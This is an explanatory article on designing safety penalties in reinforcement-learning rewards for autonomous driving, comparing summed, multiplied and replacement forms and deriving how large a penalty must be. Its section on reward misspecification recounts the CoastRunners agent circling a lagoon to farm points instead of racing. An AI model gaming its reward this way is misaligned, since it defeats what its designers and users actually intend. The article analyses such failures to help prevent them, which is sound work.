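# Safety Terms in the Rewards of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning: Design, Use on Vehicles and Unintended Trade-offs

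## Background: rewards, dynamics models and safety terms

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total reward. The reward is a number that the agent receives at every step, calculated with a formula that the designer usually writes by hand. In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent also learns to predict the results of its actions, and it uses those predictions either to choose its next action or to practise on predicted outcomes. To discourage harm, the designer can add a safety term to the formula, for example a penalty for collisions or for following another vehicle too closely. The agent maximises the sum of all the terms, so the effect of a safety term depends on the rest of the formula.

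### A car, a destination and some pedestrians

Suppose an agent drives a car to a destination past pedestrians. The state is the situation at one moment, including the car's position and speed, where the pedestrians are and how they are moving, and how much of the route remains. An action is a command to the steering, throttle and brake, issued perhaps ten times a second. The policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, and is usually a neural network. After each action the car is in a new state and the reward function returns a number, such as 1 point for every ten metres of progress and 100 on arrival. The full sequence of states and actions is a trajectory. A real car never observes the full state (a parked van can hide a child), so the policy works from camera images and other measurements, often with some memory of earlier ones.

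What the agent tries to maximise is the return. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines it as the sum of the rewards from now on, with each later reward scaled down:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the current step, r₁ is the reward at the next step, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. Because the future is uncertain, the agent tries to maximize the expected return, which is the average return over the trajectories its policy could produce. In Murphy's example, with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17, so the agent has a mild incentive to reach it sooner.

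The discount factor also reduces the weight of penalties for later events, so even a large penalty may count for little if γ is small and the event is far off. Murphy notes that with steps of a tenth of a second, γ = 0.95 corresponds to a horizon of about two seconds. By the formula above, a collision five seconds away (50 steps) would count for 8% of its nominal penalty with γ = 0.95 and 61% with γ = 0.99.

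With a safety term, the reward at each step has the general form

R = R_task − w × C

where R_task is the task reward, C measures harm or risk at that step (1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, for instance), and w is the penalty weight. Since the return is a sum, it splits the same way, into a task return minus w times the accumulated harm. Suppose, with invented numbers and no discounting, that driving briskly past a crossing earns a task return of 10 and hits someone once in 1,000 trips, while slowing down earns 9 and never hits anyone. At w = 500 the brisk policy has an expected return of 9.5 and wins. At w = 2,000 it has 8 and loses.

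Engineers who work on motion planning and control often write the reward as a cost to minimise. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) treat the two as equivalent, since a cost is a reward multiplied by −1. They also list what the formula for a real car might have to cover: progress, time, collisions, traffic law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience, and effects on everyone outside it. So R_task and C are usually sums themselves, and it is not always obvious which one an item belongs in.

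### Learning with and without a dynamics model

A model-free agent learns its policy, or an estimate of the return from each action, directly from experience, without predicting the next state. Moerland, Broekens and colleagues (2020), in *Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, explain the difference by the order in which an agent can try actions. A model-free agent has to continue from the state its last action produced, while an agent with a model can return to the same state repeatedly and try different actions. A car that braked late for a pedestrian cannot go back and brake early, but it can compare the two in a model. Model-free methods may also need a lot of interaction to find a good policy, as Murphy points out. This is a serious objection to using them on roads with people.

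The dynamics model, which many papers call a world model, predicts the next state from the current state and action. It is trained by ordinary supervised learning, in which the agent records what it did and what happened next, then fits the model to that record. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the usual names for the two main ways to use the model. In decision-time planning, the agent consults the model while it is acting. In background planning, it uses the model to improve itself between actions.

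BADGR, a 17 kg wheeled robot at the University of California, Berkeley, is an example of decision-time planning on real hardware (Kahn, Abbeel and Levine, 2020). The robot drove outdoors under a random controller for 42 hours and labelled its own data, using a laser scanner or motion sensor to detect collisions and the motion sensor to detect bumpy ground. A neural network then learned to use the current camera image and a sequence of intended actions to predict, for each future step, the robot's position and whether it would collide or hit a bump.

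To drive, the robot generates many candidate action sequences at each step, runs each sequence through the network, and scores the predicted events with the reward function. It then averages the candidates, giving far more weight to the high-scoring ones, carries out the first action of this average, and starts again from the new camera image. Control engineers call this model predictive control. The planning horizon is the number of steps that the agent looks ahead.

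The reward enters at the scoring stage and nowhere else. For BADGR it is the negative of a sum over the predicted steps:

collision + α₁ × (heading away from the goal) + α₂ × (bumpiness)

Each of the three quantities lies between 0 and 1, and the user sets the weights α₁ and α₂. If the network predicts a collision, all three become 1, so no step can be penalized more than one with a predicted collision.

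The most common current form of background planning trains a policy on imagined trajectories. The standard example is DreamerV3. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) reports tests of it on more than 150 tasks in games and simulated control, none of which involved a real vehicle. While the agent interacts with its environment, it stores its experience and trains a world model on it. Starting from stored situations, the model generates trajectories of 16 steps, with the current policy choosing the actions. A second network, the critic, estimates the return beyond the sixteenth step, and the policy shifts towards actions that led to higher returns. When DreamerV3 acts in its environment, it takes actions directly from the policy, without lookahead. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026)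 describes the same arrangement for automated driving, with the reward function applied to the model's latent (internal) states.

DreamerV3 scores imagined steps with a reward predictor, a part of the world model trained on the rewards the agent actually received. A collision penalty can therefore affect the policy only to the extent that the predictor has learned to recognise collisions. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) treats reward prediction as a source of error distinct from a faulty dynamics model. It shows that if the predicted reward is never wrong by more than ε, the resulting error in the return is at most ε/(1 − γ), or about 333ε at DreamerV3's γ of 0.997. It also proves, for a basic learning algorithm called REINFORCE, that random errors averaging zero do not bias learning, but systematic errors can, however many trajectories the agent imagines.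 A predictor that consistently underrated near misses would make a systematic error.

Moerland and colleagues reserve "model-based reinforcement learning" for agents that also learn a policy or value function covering all states, which excludes pure planning over a learned model, as in BADGR. Murphy uses the term for both, and this wider sense is more convenient for discussing safety terms.

### Changing the reward and keeping the model

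The dynamics are facts about the road and the people on it, while the reward is the designer's choice of what the agent should aim for. For example, the size of the penalty for hitting a pedestrian does not affect how a pedestrian moves when a car approaches at 30 km/h. If an agent stores the dynamics and the reward separately, either can in principle be changed without changing the other.

Changing the reward takes almost no work in decision-time planning. BADGR's driving procedure takes the trained network and the reward function as separate inputs, so a user can change a weight and the next plan will reflect it. Kahn and colleagues ran the robot in an urban setting with and without the bumpiness term. It reached the goal in all 25 runs either way, but average measured bumpiness was 8.7 with the term and 15.0 without. They do not explicitly say that both sets of runs used the same trained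 network, but the method would not have required a second one.

An agent that trains in imagination has more to redo when the reward changes. *Decoupling Dynamics and Reward for Transfer Learning* (2018) explains that if only the reward changes, the agent can keep its dynamics module but needs a new reward module, a new value function (its estimate of expected return) and a new policy. Khanzada and Kwon (2025), in *InDRiVE*, tried this on an agent of the DreamerV3 type in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. For 500,000 steps the agent explored a simulated town with no task reward, seeking only situations in which eight predictors disagreed about what would come next. They then froze the world model and spent 10,000 further steps training a reward predictor and a driving policy for each of two tasks. Both tasks used the same reward formula, with different weights and target speeds. Lane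 following had a collision weight of 30 and a target speed of 5 metres per second, while collision avoidance had a collision weight of 80, a target speed of 3 metres per second and half as much weight on progress.

After this short second stage, the collision-avoidance agent completed 94.8% of its runs without a recorded failure in a town it had not trained in. An agent trained from scratch on the task reward for 510,000 steps completed 88.4%. In the training town, however, the agent trained from scratch followed lanes better, at 100% against 97.6% with reuse. Khanzada and Kwon also simplified the driving by fixing the brake at zero, so the car could slow down only by coasting, which would be unsafe around pedestrians.

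A model-free agent's value estimates are sums of past rewards, so the old reward is mixed into everything the agent has learned, and there is no separate part to keep. If w changes, the agent must learn further, either from new driving or from stored experience with the rewards recalculated. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also notes that model-based agents are flexible but must search through possible futures when the new reward arrives.

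The separation still has limits. A new safety term can only use quantities that the model predicts. BADGR's network predicts position, collisions and bumps, so a penalty for passing within a metre of someone would need new labels and new training. The model also has to be accurate wherever the vehicle goes under the new reward. Kahn and colleagues assume that the robot can learn only about events it has experienced, and that experiencing them, collisions included, is acceptable. Accepting collisions is reasonable for their 17 kg robot among bushes, which they tested only where nothing else was moving, but not for a car among pedestrians.

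### When the reward is wrong

Reward misspecification occurs when an agent scores well on its reward function but does poorly at what its designer intended. Knox and colleagues point out that even a perfect optimiser is only as good as the measure it optimises.

The best-known early example is in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei about an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Players understand that the aim is to finish quickly and ahead of the others, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and does not directly reward progress around the course. The researchers had assumed that the score would reflect how well the agent raced. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its turns to hit them as they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed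 other boats and went the wrong way, but on average it scored 20% more than human players.

DeepMind (2020) later described the targets as a shaping reward, meaning extra reward that guides learning towards the real goal, and said they had changed which policy was best. Murphy gives the form of shaping reward that cannot do this, F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where s is the present state, s′ the next one, and Φ any function that assigns a number to each state. The targets gave the boat reward on every lap of the lagoon. With γ = 1, F would have given it a total of zero for each lap that returned to its starting state, because the changes in Φ cancel out.

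The boat race often comes up in discussions of AI safety. The score that the post describes contained no safety term, though the case is easy to misremember as a safety penalty that failed. Points came from targets, and neither fires nor crashes reduced the score. Better prediction would not have solved the problem, since an agent with a perfect model of the game and a long enough horizon would still have had good reason to head for the same lagoon. Subtracting points for each crash would have added a safety term, but if its weight were small enough, going to the lagoon might still have earned the most points.

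A safety term reduces the reward when harm occurs, but enough task reward can outweigh that penalty, whereas a constraint is a limit that the policy must respect regardless of reward. In *Navigation World Models* (2024), for example, the planner enforces constraints outside the reward by setting forbidden actions to zero and optimising only the rest. In one test, it set forward motion to zero during the first three steps.

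## Kinds of safety term and how they are combined with the task reward

In the formula R_task − w × C, C can stand for a collision, a situation that may lead to one, a broken rule or a rough ride, and most designers include several of these. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) sorts the terms of published driving rewards into safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules. Progress, usually measured as distance covered or speed, is the task reward. The other three classes are mostly penalties.

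The classes are not sharply separated. *A Survey of Deep RL and IL for Autonomous Driving Policy Learning* (Zhu and Zhao, 2021) classifies leaving the road under safety but drifting from the lane centre under traffic rules. The main industry standards for vehicle safety do not settle such questions. Abouelazm and colleagues reviewed them and found no definition of safety that a designer could turn into a reward.

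### What the terms measure

The simplest safety term is a fixed penalty x for any collision:

r = −x if there is a collision, 0 otherwise

Abouelazm and colleagues cite twelve works that use a fixed collision penalty. It needs only a collision detector, but it does not account for severity, so scraping a bollard at walking pace incurs the same penalty as hitting a pedestrian at speed. It also does not account for anything before the impact, so a car that misses a cyclist by ten centimetres scores as well as one that leaves two metres.

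Some designers make the penalty grow with the speed of impact. One version in the review is

r = −x × (v² + 0.5)

where v is the vehicle's own speed when it hits something. With v in metres per second, a collision at 10 m/s costs about 22 times as much as one at 2 m/s. Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Progress and Safety*, use a much flatter formula, −(0.5 + 0.5 × v/v_max), under which a crash at top speed costs only twice as much as one at a standstill. Neither formula takes account of who was hit, or of how fast the other party was moving. Other designers set separate penalties for pedestrians, vehicles and fixed objects, or use the damage that a simulator calculates. The review points out that damage is extremely hard to calculate for a real crash.

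To penalise risk before anything happens, a designer can use time to collision (TTC), the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing:

r = −f(TTC) if TTC is below a threshold, 0 otherwise

The function f may be a constant, or it may be the inverse of the time to collision (1/TTC), so that the penalty rises as the collision gets nearer. For crossing traffic, the 2025 reward uses a logarithmic penalty that starts at a TTC of 7 seconds. If the logarithm is base 10, which fits the stated range of 0 to 1, the penalty is 0.3 at 3.5 seconds and reaches its maximum of 1 at 0.7 seconds.

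When two cars travel at the same speed, the distance between them is not closing and TTC is infinite, even if one is only a few metres behind the other on a motorway. A penalty on distance covers this case. *LA-RL* (Shu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses both penalties for simulated highway driving, in the form −c/TTC and −c/distance. However, a distance penalty also penalises the small gaps that are normal in a traffic jam. The 2024 review prefers TTC because a small value nearly always calls for an immediate response.

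A more elaborate distance term asks how much room a car would need if things went badly. The 2025 reward borrows its answer from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules for minimum distances between vehicles. The desired gap behind another car is

(distance covered during the reaction time, while still accelerating) + (own stopping distance under gentle braking) − (leader's stopping distance under hard braking)

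With the published settings (a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, acceleration of 6 m/s², and braking at 4 and 8 m/s²), this distance is 7.4 metres when both cars travel at 6 m/s, although their TTC would be infinite because their speeds are equal.

Abouelazm and colleagues tested the full risk term, which combines these distance and TTC penalties, on a model-free agent at junctions without traffic lights in the CARLA simulator. With the risk term, the share of runs that ended in a collision fell from 35.5% to 19.6% in the lightest traffic and from 62.7% to 38.8% in the densest, but more runs ended off the road. Even in the lightest traffic, the agent crashed in about a fifth of its runs, which is far too often for a real street. The experiment is still fair evidence that penalising risky situations teaches an agent something that a collision penalty alone does not.

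Penalties for leaving the road or breaking a rule are usually fixed amounts too. In the 2025 reward, leaving the road carries a penalty of 1 before weighting and ends the run, while speeding or running a red light carries a penalty of 1 and the run continues. Other designers grade the penalty by how far the car exceeds the limit. These terms compare the car's position and speed with a map but don't account for the reason for the breach, so crossing a lane marking to get round a parked van counts the same as drifting over it. The review found no reward with a mechanism for obeying several traffic laws at once and relaxing one of them when the situation requires it. The rules in use are also the easy ones; the 2025 reward, for example, does not cover giving way to pedestrians at crossings, which the researchers leave to other work.

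Comfort penalties usually apply to acceleration, steering and jerk, which is the rate of change of acceleration. The 2025 version is

r = −⅓ × (acceleration/maximum + steering rate/maximum + jerk/maximum)

An alternative is to set thresholds. nuPlan, a simulator and benchmark built from recorded driving, allows acceleration between −4.05 and 2.40 m/s² and jerk up to 8.37 m/s³, limits that its makers took from human driving. An emergency stop at 8 m/s² is nearly twice the braking limit, so the penalty applies to a manoeuvre that might prevent a crash. The 2024 review notes this conflict in two rewards that penalise hard braking. A comfort term is also a poor measure of how passengers actually feel, because comfort depends partly on perception.

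### Adding the terms together

The usual way to combine the terms is a weighted sum:

R = w₁ × r_safety + w₂ × r_progress + w₃ × r_comfort + w₄ × r_rules

Zhu and Zhao described this as the common practice in 2021 and found the terms hard to balance. Model-based agents use it too. The reward for Think2Drive, a DreamerV3 agent that drives in CARLA, adds terms for speed, distance travelled, deviation from the route and steering. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) rebuilt it from the published description, filling in missing details themselves. In their version, a collision gives −1 minus the speed in metres per second, so −11 at 10 m/s.

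Abouelazm and colleagues object to summing the terms. Thirteen of the works they reviewed add the terms without weights, which expresses no priority between safety and progress. (The sizes of the terms then act as weights, even if nobody intended them to.) Designers who do use weights mostly tune them by hand with little guidance, and weights that suit one manoeuvre may not suit another.

The 2025 reward makes the weights easier to read by scaling each term to a range of 0 to 1. Progress then has a weight of 1, driving style ¼ and comfort 1/16. But the reward is still a sum between the start and end of a run, so enough progress can make up for a given amount of risk.

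Strict ranking, or lexicographic order, avoids this by having the agent compare two actions on the most important objective and consider the next one only if the first does not decide between them. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) ranks safety first, then risk, lane keeping, progress and comfort. The review criticizes such schemes because two objectives cannot have equal importance, and because the version it examined needs a hand-tuned threshold for each objective. Without some threshold, a tiny difference in safety would outweigh any amount of progress.

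### Multiplying progress by safety

In a product, each safety or comfort term is a factor between 0 and 1 that scales progress down. The reward in *CaRL* is

r = (percentage of the route completed in this step) × p₁ × p₂ × … − T

Each factor p is 1 if the car is driving properly. Driving on the pavement or in an oncoming lane sets a factor to 0. The speeding factor falls steadily from 1 at the limit to 0 at 8 km/h above it, and exceeding all the comfort thresholds halves the reward. A predicted collision within one second also halves the reward. In CARLA, this penalty lasts for the next 500 simulator steps, or 50 seconds at the training rate of ten steps per second. Otherwise, a near miss lasting half a second would reduce the reward for only half a second of progress.

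An actual collision ends the run, with a small extra penalty of T = 1 on a scale where the complete route is worth 100. The agent mainly loses the reward it could still have collected, so a crash matters less when little reward is left. Jaeger and colleagues found this to be a problem on nuPlan, where each run lasts 15 seconds and the car may finish its route earlier. Their agents drove aggressively to make quick progress and took less care to avoid collisions. The researchers therefore added a constant bonus for every step without a terminal failure, worth 60 of the 100 available points over a full run. By their formula the bonus is 0.4 points per step, so a crash after three seconds forfeits 48 points of the bonus.

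They also compared this product reward with that of Roach, an earlier driving agent, which sums terms for matching a target speed, position and heading. Both agents were model-free and drove only in simulation. CARLA's driving score, used for the comparison, runs from 0 to 100 and combines route completion with penalties for infractions. With 256 samples per training update, the sum scored 34 and the product 21. With 1,024 samples, the product scored 38 and the sum 2, because the agent trained on the sum was stuck in a policy of not driving on many routes.

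This result is weaker evidence for the product than it seems, because the Roach reward also differs from the *CaRL* reward in taking its targets from hand-written rules. On nuPlan, the score rose when *CaRL* added the factors for TTC, comfort and speed to the progress term instead of multiplying by them. It went from 91.3 to 93.9 in traffic replayed from a recording, and from 90.6 to 93.1 in traffic that reacts. However, that version trained on twice as much data, and the nuPlan score also adds up those same quantities. In early tests in CARLA the summed reward did worse, because a car that never moved received the maximum value for all three factors.

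Multiplying reward terms can also cause problems. If a factor can reach 0, an agent that cannot yet drive smoothly may get no reward to learn from, so Jaeger and colleagues keep the comfort factor above 0. A product of non-negative numbers cannot fall below 0, so a crash that sets it to 0 is no worse than staying parked. The quantity being multiplied also should not be negative. In *LA-RL*, Shu and colleagues add efficiency and safety terms, then multiply the sum by 1 on the road and 0 off it. The sum can be negative when another car is dangerously close, and by this formula leaving the road would then raise the reward to 0.

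### Replacing the return after a failure

The third way to combine the terms is to replace the ordinary reward with a fixed penalty after a serious failure. The replacement may cover one step or several. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) replaces the reward only for the step in which a catastrophic event occurs, so the agent keeps the reward it earned earlier.

Selim, Cipriani and Johansson (2026), in *Beyond Policy Support*, replace the return of a whole manoeuvre. Their agent plans 32 steps at a time, or 3.2 seconds, and learns from recorded driving in the nuPlan data, without a dynamics model. The return for each stretch is

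R = −5 if the vehicle collides, or leaves the drivable area by more than 0.5 metres, at any step

R = the discounted sum of the 32 step rewards otherwise, with γ = 0.99

After a failure, training also leaves out the estimated value of everything beyond the 32 steps. For a stretch without a failure, the reward at each step is a product with two subtractions:

r = progress × (area × centre × direction × speed × TTC × comfort) − area penalty − TTC penalty

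Progress is measured along the preferred route relative to speed. Driving backwards earns nothing, and progress beyond the distance the speed limit allows earns nothing extra. The six factors cover staying on the drivable area, keeping to the lane centre, facing the right way, respecting the speed limit, keeping a safe TTC and driving smoothly (comfort). The comfort factor has a minimum of 0.5, and the others cannot go below 0.1. Poor driving therefore reduces the reward for progress but never makes it negative.

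The two subtracted penalties apply only near the limits. For example, the TTC factor varies for TTCs between 0.5 and 3 seconds, while the TTC penalty starts below 0.95 seconds. A vehicle that gets very close to another therefore receives little reward for its progress and is also penalized.

Whether the penalty replaces one step or all 32 makes a large difference. Suppose a vehicle earns the full progress of 1 at every step. Its return over a clean stretch is 27.5, and a cautious vehicle with 80% of that progress gets 22.0. If the fast vehicle crashes at the last step and −5 replaces only that step's reward, its return is still 23.1, more than the cautious vehicle's. With the formula of Selim and colleagues, it is −5. (These figures are a calculation from the published formula, and leave out anything that happens after the 3.2 seconds.)

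The experiments test a penalty, separate from the reward, on manoeuvres that do not fit how the surrounding traffic behaved in the recording. The comparisons keep the reward formula fixed, so they do not show how much it contributes. Without the penalty, learning from the reward scored higher than plain imitation of the recorded drivers on a set of hard scenarios with reactive traffic (70.1 against 68.2), but lower on randomly chosen scenarios with replayed traffic (90.7 against 92.0). With the penalty, the scores were 72.9 and 93.3. The researchers also ran the complete system on a full-size truck on a snow-covered test track, where it followed other vehicles, dealt with overtaking and drove round bends. They describe these runs as qualitative evidence and give no scores for them.

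### The same three drives under each form

An example with invented numbers shows how much the form of the safety term matters. Three cars drive behind a cyclist for a few seconds, and each earns one point per metre. The first stays well back and covers 30 metres. The second covers 50 metres and at one moment comes within a second of hitting the cyclist. The third drives like the second but hits the cyclist at the end of its 50 metres.

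In the table, the light weights subtract 5 for a near miss and 10 for a crash, and the heavy weights subtract 25 and 100. Both penalties apply to the third car. The product halves the total for a near miss and sets it to 0 for a crash. Replacement sets the total to −5 for a crash and otherwise leaves it unchanged.

| Form of reward | Safe and slow | Fast, near miss | Fast, crash | Best to worst |
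|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, light weights | 30 | 45 | 35 | near miss, crash, safe |
| Sum, heavy weights | 30 | 25 | −75 | safe, near miss, crash |
| Product | 30 | 25 | 0 | safe, near miss, crash |
| Replacement only | 30 | 50 | −5 | near miss, safe, crash |
| Product and replacement | 30 | 25 | −5 | safe, near miss, crash |

With light weights, the sum ranks hitting the cyclist above driving safely. Heavy weights correct this and give the same order as the product, but only for drives of this length. If every distance doubles and each event still happens once, the sum with heavy weights gives the safe car 60 and the near miss 75, so the near miss ranks higher. The product gives them 60 and 50 and keeps its order because it takes away a share of the progress instead of a fixed amount. This holds only if the factor applies to the whole drive, so it matters that *CaRL* extends the reduction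 for so long.

Replacement alone ranks the crash last but does not penalise the near miss. The second and third cars may be following the same fast policy with different luck. With these numbers, replacement alone would favour the fast policy over the safe one if fewer than 36% of its drives ended in a crash. A larger penalty would lower this threshold. The product favours the safe policy even if the fast one never crashes, because every fast drive in the example includes a near miss.

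### A test of a safety-gated progress reward

Researchers have also used a benchmark's score directly as the reward. *NAVSIM* (2024) describes a benchmark that takes scenes from recorded real driving and simulates a planned path for a few seconds, while other road users move as they did in the recording. Its score combines a product and a sum, in the form that *ReactDrive* (2026) sets out:

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5 × TTC + 5 × EP + 2 × C) / 12

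NC is 0 after a collision for which the car is at fault, and DAC is 0 if the car leaves the drivable area. EP is progress as a share of what a reference planner could safely achieve, and C is comfort. *iPad* (2025) specifies that hitting a fixed object sets NC to 0.5 instead of 0, and that the TTC term drops from 1 to 0 if the time to collision is ever less than one second. The terms for collisions and road departures multiply the score, while the term for near misses is only part of a sum. If both rides are comfortable, a car that makes full progress with a near miss scores 7/12, the same as a car that stays safely still.

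In *CARE-Drive*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested in simulation whether a stricter condition on progress would help. In their system, a vision-language model proposes a path of eight points over four seconds, and two smaller networks correct the positions and headings. The vision-language model also learns to predict features of future camera images, but the system does not plan by simulating outcomes with a dynamics model. During reinforcement learning, the position network generates eight candidate paths per scene, NAVSIM's scorer rates each one, and training favours those that score above average.

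The modified reward for the position network is

R_pos = PDMS + λ × gate × EP × (2 − EP)

The gate is 1 only if the path gets full marks for collisions, road, TTC and comfort, and is otherwise 0. A path with a near miss therefore gets no bonus, however much progress it makes. Four versions started from the same partly trained network and ran for five more passes through the same data, with the same settings apart from λ. Setting λ to 0 keeps the original reward. The researchers evaluated all four on the original PDMS, over the 12,146 scenes of the test set and on a scale of 0 to 100:

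| λ | Test score | Difference from the original reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (original reward) | 88.738 | – |
| 0.5 | 88.749 | +0.010 |
| 1 | 88.840 | +0.101 |
| 2 | 88.720 | −0.018 |

The best setting gained 0.101 points, and doubling that setting removed the gain. Ma and colleagues give no margin of error for this comparison. In two other comparisons on the same test set, they could not rule out chance for larger differences of 0.155 and 0.182 points, so this gain is weak evidence that the gate helped.

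The formulas suggest a reason for the small effect. Before the bonus, a path that passes all four checks scores at least 7/12, and a path with a near miss scores at most 7/12. The original reward therefore already ranks every path that passes all four checks at least as high as any path with a near miss, and higher than any path that hits something or leaves the road. The bonus can change the order only when a path fails on comfort, and the finished system's average comfort score was 100.0. For nearly all pairs of candidates, the bonus therefore changed the gap between their scores but not their order.

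The researchers also tried subtracting an explicit penalty, (1 − NC) + (1 − DAC), from the training reward. The penalty lowered the test score from 88.837 to 88.682 when applied to the position network and to 88.655 when applied to the heading network. These are the two differences that could be due to chance. The average of the penalised quantity did not fall, going from 0.0567 to 0.0575 and 0.0585 respectively. The original score already drops to 0 when a path leaves the road or hits another road user, so the penalty again mostly widened an existing gap in reward between paths with these failures and paths without them.

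## How large a penalty has to be

In the cyclist example, a crash scored higher than safe driving when the penalty was light, and lower when it was heavy. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) shows how heavy the penalty must be for an agent that learns a dynamics model. The required penalty depends on the range of the other rewards, the discount factor, and how long a crash can take to happen once it is unavoidable.

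### Deriving the bound

Thomas and colleagues start from a car that is too close to a pedestrian and moving too fast to stop in time, even if it brakes at once. This state is irrecoverable, meaning that it is not itself a violation but every sequence of actions from it leads to one. A state is safe if it is neither a violation nor irrecoverable, and an action is safe if it leads to a safe state. The designer has to list the violations, such as collisions or driving on the wrong side of the road, but not the irrecoverable states, which depend on dynamics that the agent has yet to learn.

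The derivation assumes that the dynamics are deterministic, so that the same action in the same state always has the same result. It also assumes a known number H such that a violation follows within H steps of any unsafe action, whatever the agent does next. For a car approaching an obstacle, H is roughly the time it needs to stop. (Thomas and colleagues define H from the irrecoverable state, but their proof needs it counted from the unsafe action, which can be one step earlier. This makes little difference to the numbers.)

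Ordinary rewards lie between r_min and r_max. After a violation, the agent receives −C at every step forever. Here C is the size of the penalty, not the measure of harm in the earlier formula.

The best that can follow an unsafe action is the top reward for H steps and −C from then on:

unsafe action ≤ [r_max(1 − γ^H) − Cγ^H] / (1 − γ)

A safe state always offers at least one action that leads to another safe state, so after a safe action the agent can avoid violations for ever. At worst it earns the lowest reward all the way:

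safe action ≥ r_min / (1 − γ)

Every safe action is worth more than every unsafe one if the first quantity is smaller than the second. Multiplying both by (1 − γ) gives

r_max(1 − γ^H) − Cγ^H < r_min

and solving for C gives the bound:

C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max

An agent that maximises its return exactly will then never take an unsafe action while a safe one is available.

A penalty of C at every step forever, starting at the violation, is equivalent to a single penalty of C/(1 − γ) at the violation. The table gives both for rewards between 0 and 1, with times based on ten steps per second. The row for 38 steps roughly matches the time a car takes to stop from 30 m/s when braking at 8 m/s².

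| H | Discount factor | C must exceed | Equivalent one-off penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps (1 second) | 0.99 | 0.106 | 10.6 |
| 38 steps (3.8 seconds) | 0.99 | 0.465 | 46.5 |
| 100 steps (10 seconds) | 0.99 | 1.73 | 173 |
| 10 steps (1 second) | 0.95 | 0.67 | 13.4 |
| 100 steps (10 seconds) | 0.95 | 168 | 3,360 |

A penalty of 10.6 is enough, even though the agent could earn up to 100 by driving on forever, because it only has to cancel what the agent can gain before the crash. Ten steps at full reward are worth 9.56, and a penalty of 10.6 that arrives ten steps later is also worth 9.56 now. With a longer delay, the agent can collect more before the crash and discounts the penalty more heavily, so the required penalty rises quickly, especially if γ is low.

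### Why the threshold differs so much between tasks

Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, proved a more general result for deterministic systems. If failure always occurs within some fixed time after it becomes unavoidable, every optimal policy is safe once the penalty exceeds a finite threshold. These policies are also optimal among safe policies, because a penalty that the agent never incurs does not reduce its return. In theory, a designer who is unsure of the threshold can therefore choose a very large penalty.

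The threshold in their formula grows exponentially with the time to failure. In one of their examples, a robot loses 1 point per unit of time while on a shelf and gains 1 per unit while falling off it. With their settings, the penalty for hitting the floor must exceed 4.4 if the fall lasts one unit of time and 39 if it lasts three. They conclude that if one bad state leads to another, it is better to penalise the first, so the robot should be penalised for stepping off the shelf. A time-to-collision penalty has the same advantage over a penalty for the collision.

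The threshold also depends on where the agent can earn its reward. Massiani and colleagues simulated a satellite that must neither crash nor drift out of radio range, and tried three task rewards:

- A reward of 1 for staying exactly at the target orbit, and 0 elsewhere. Any penalty above zero is enough, since a satellite that is going to fail gains nothing on the way.
- A reward of 1 for being near the target height at any speed. The penalty has to be about 111, because a satellite can collect this reward while it is heading for failure.
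- A cost of 1 for moving fast, plus a cost for using the thruster. The penalty has to be about 136, because some safe states have become expensive to be in.

The task rewards are of similar size in all three cases, so a rule such as "ten times the largest reward" would not have been reliable. Most driving rewards resemble the second case, because a car earns reward for progress until it hits something.

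A penalty above the threshold makes the agent avoid the violation but gives it no reason to keep a safety margin. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (Hao, 2026) tested whether a larger penalty would produce a margin anyway. A simulated robot arm, which learned without a dynamics model, had to reach a target past two pillars that it could not observe. The penalty for each step inside a pillar was 0.2, and Hao raised it to 5 and then to 10. Another version kept the penalty at 0.2 and added penalties for coming within 80 mm of a pillar and for passing above the pillars' height.

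| Reward | Average closest distance in training conditions | Reached target without collision, larger pillars |
|---|---|---|
| Collision penalty 0.2 | 9.6 mm | 9.5% |
| Collision penalty 5 | 9.9 mm | 8.8% |
| Collision penalty 10 | 17.3 mm | 18.0% |
| Collision penalty 0.2, plus proximity and height penalties | 47.9 mm | 89.4% |

The larger pillars had a radius of 55 mm, compared with 30 mm in training. Removing only the proximity penalty brought the distance back down to 8.4 mm. Hao could not rule out that an even larger collision penalty would help, but the sizes tested were a poor substitute for penalising proximity directly.

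### When the outcome is uncertain

On a real road hardly any action is perfectly safe, because another driver can always do something unexpected. The bound does not cover this because it compares certain safety with a certain crash. When a crash is unlikely, the penalty has to be larger to make up for the low probability. In the earlier crossing example, where brisk driving hit someone once in 1,000 trips, a penalty of 500 was still too small.

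Thomas and colleagues outline an extension to chance events, without testing it. Suppose that after an acceptable action the agent can keep the probability of a violation below p. After an unacceptable one, a violation follows within H steps with a probability of at least q, whatever the agent does. The main condition becomes

C > [r_max(1 − qγ^H) − (1 − p)r_min] / (qγ^H − p)

With rewards from 0 to 1, γ = 0.99, H = 10 and p = 1%, C must exceed 1.24 if q is 50% and 11.3 if q is 10%. These values are equivalent to one-off penalties of about 124 and 1,130, compared with 10.6 when the crash is certain.

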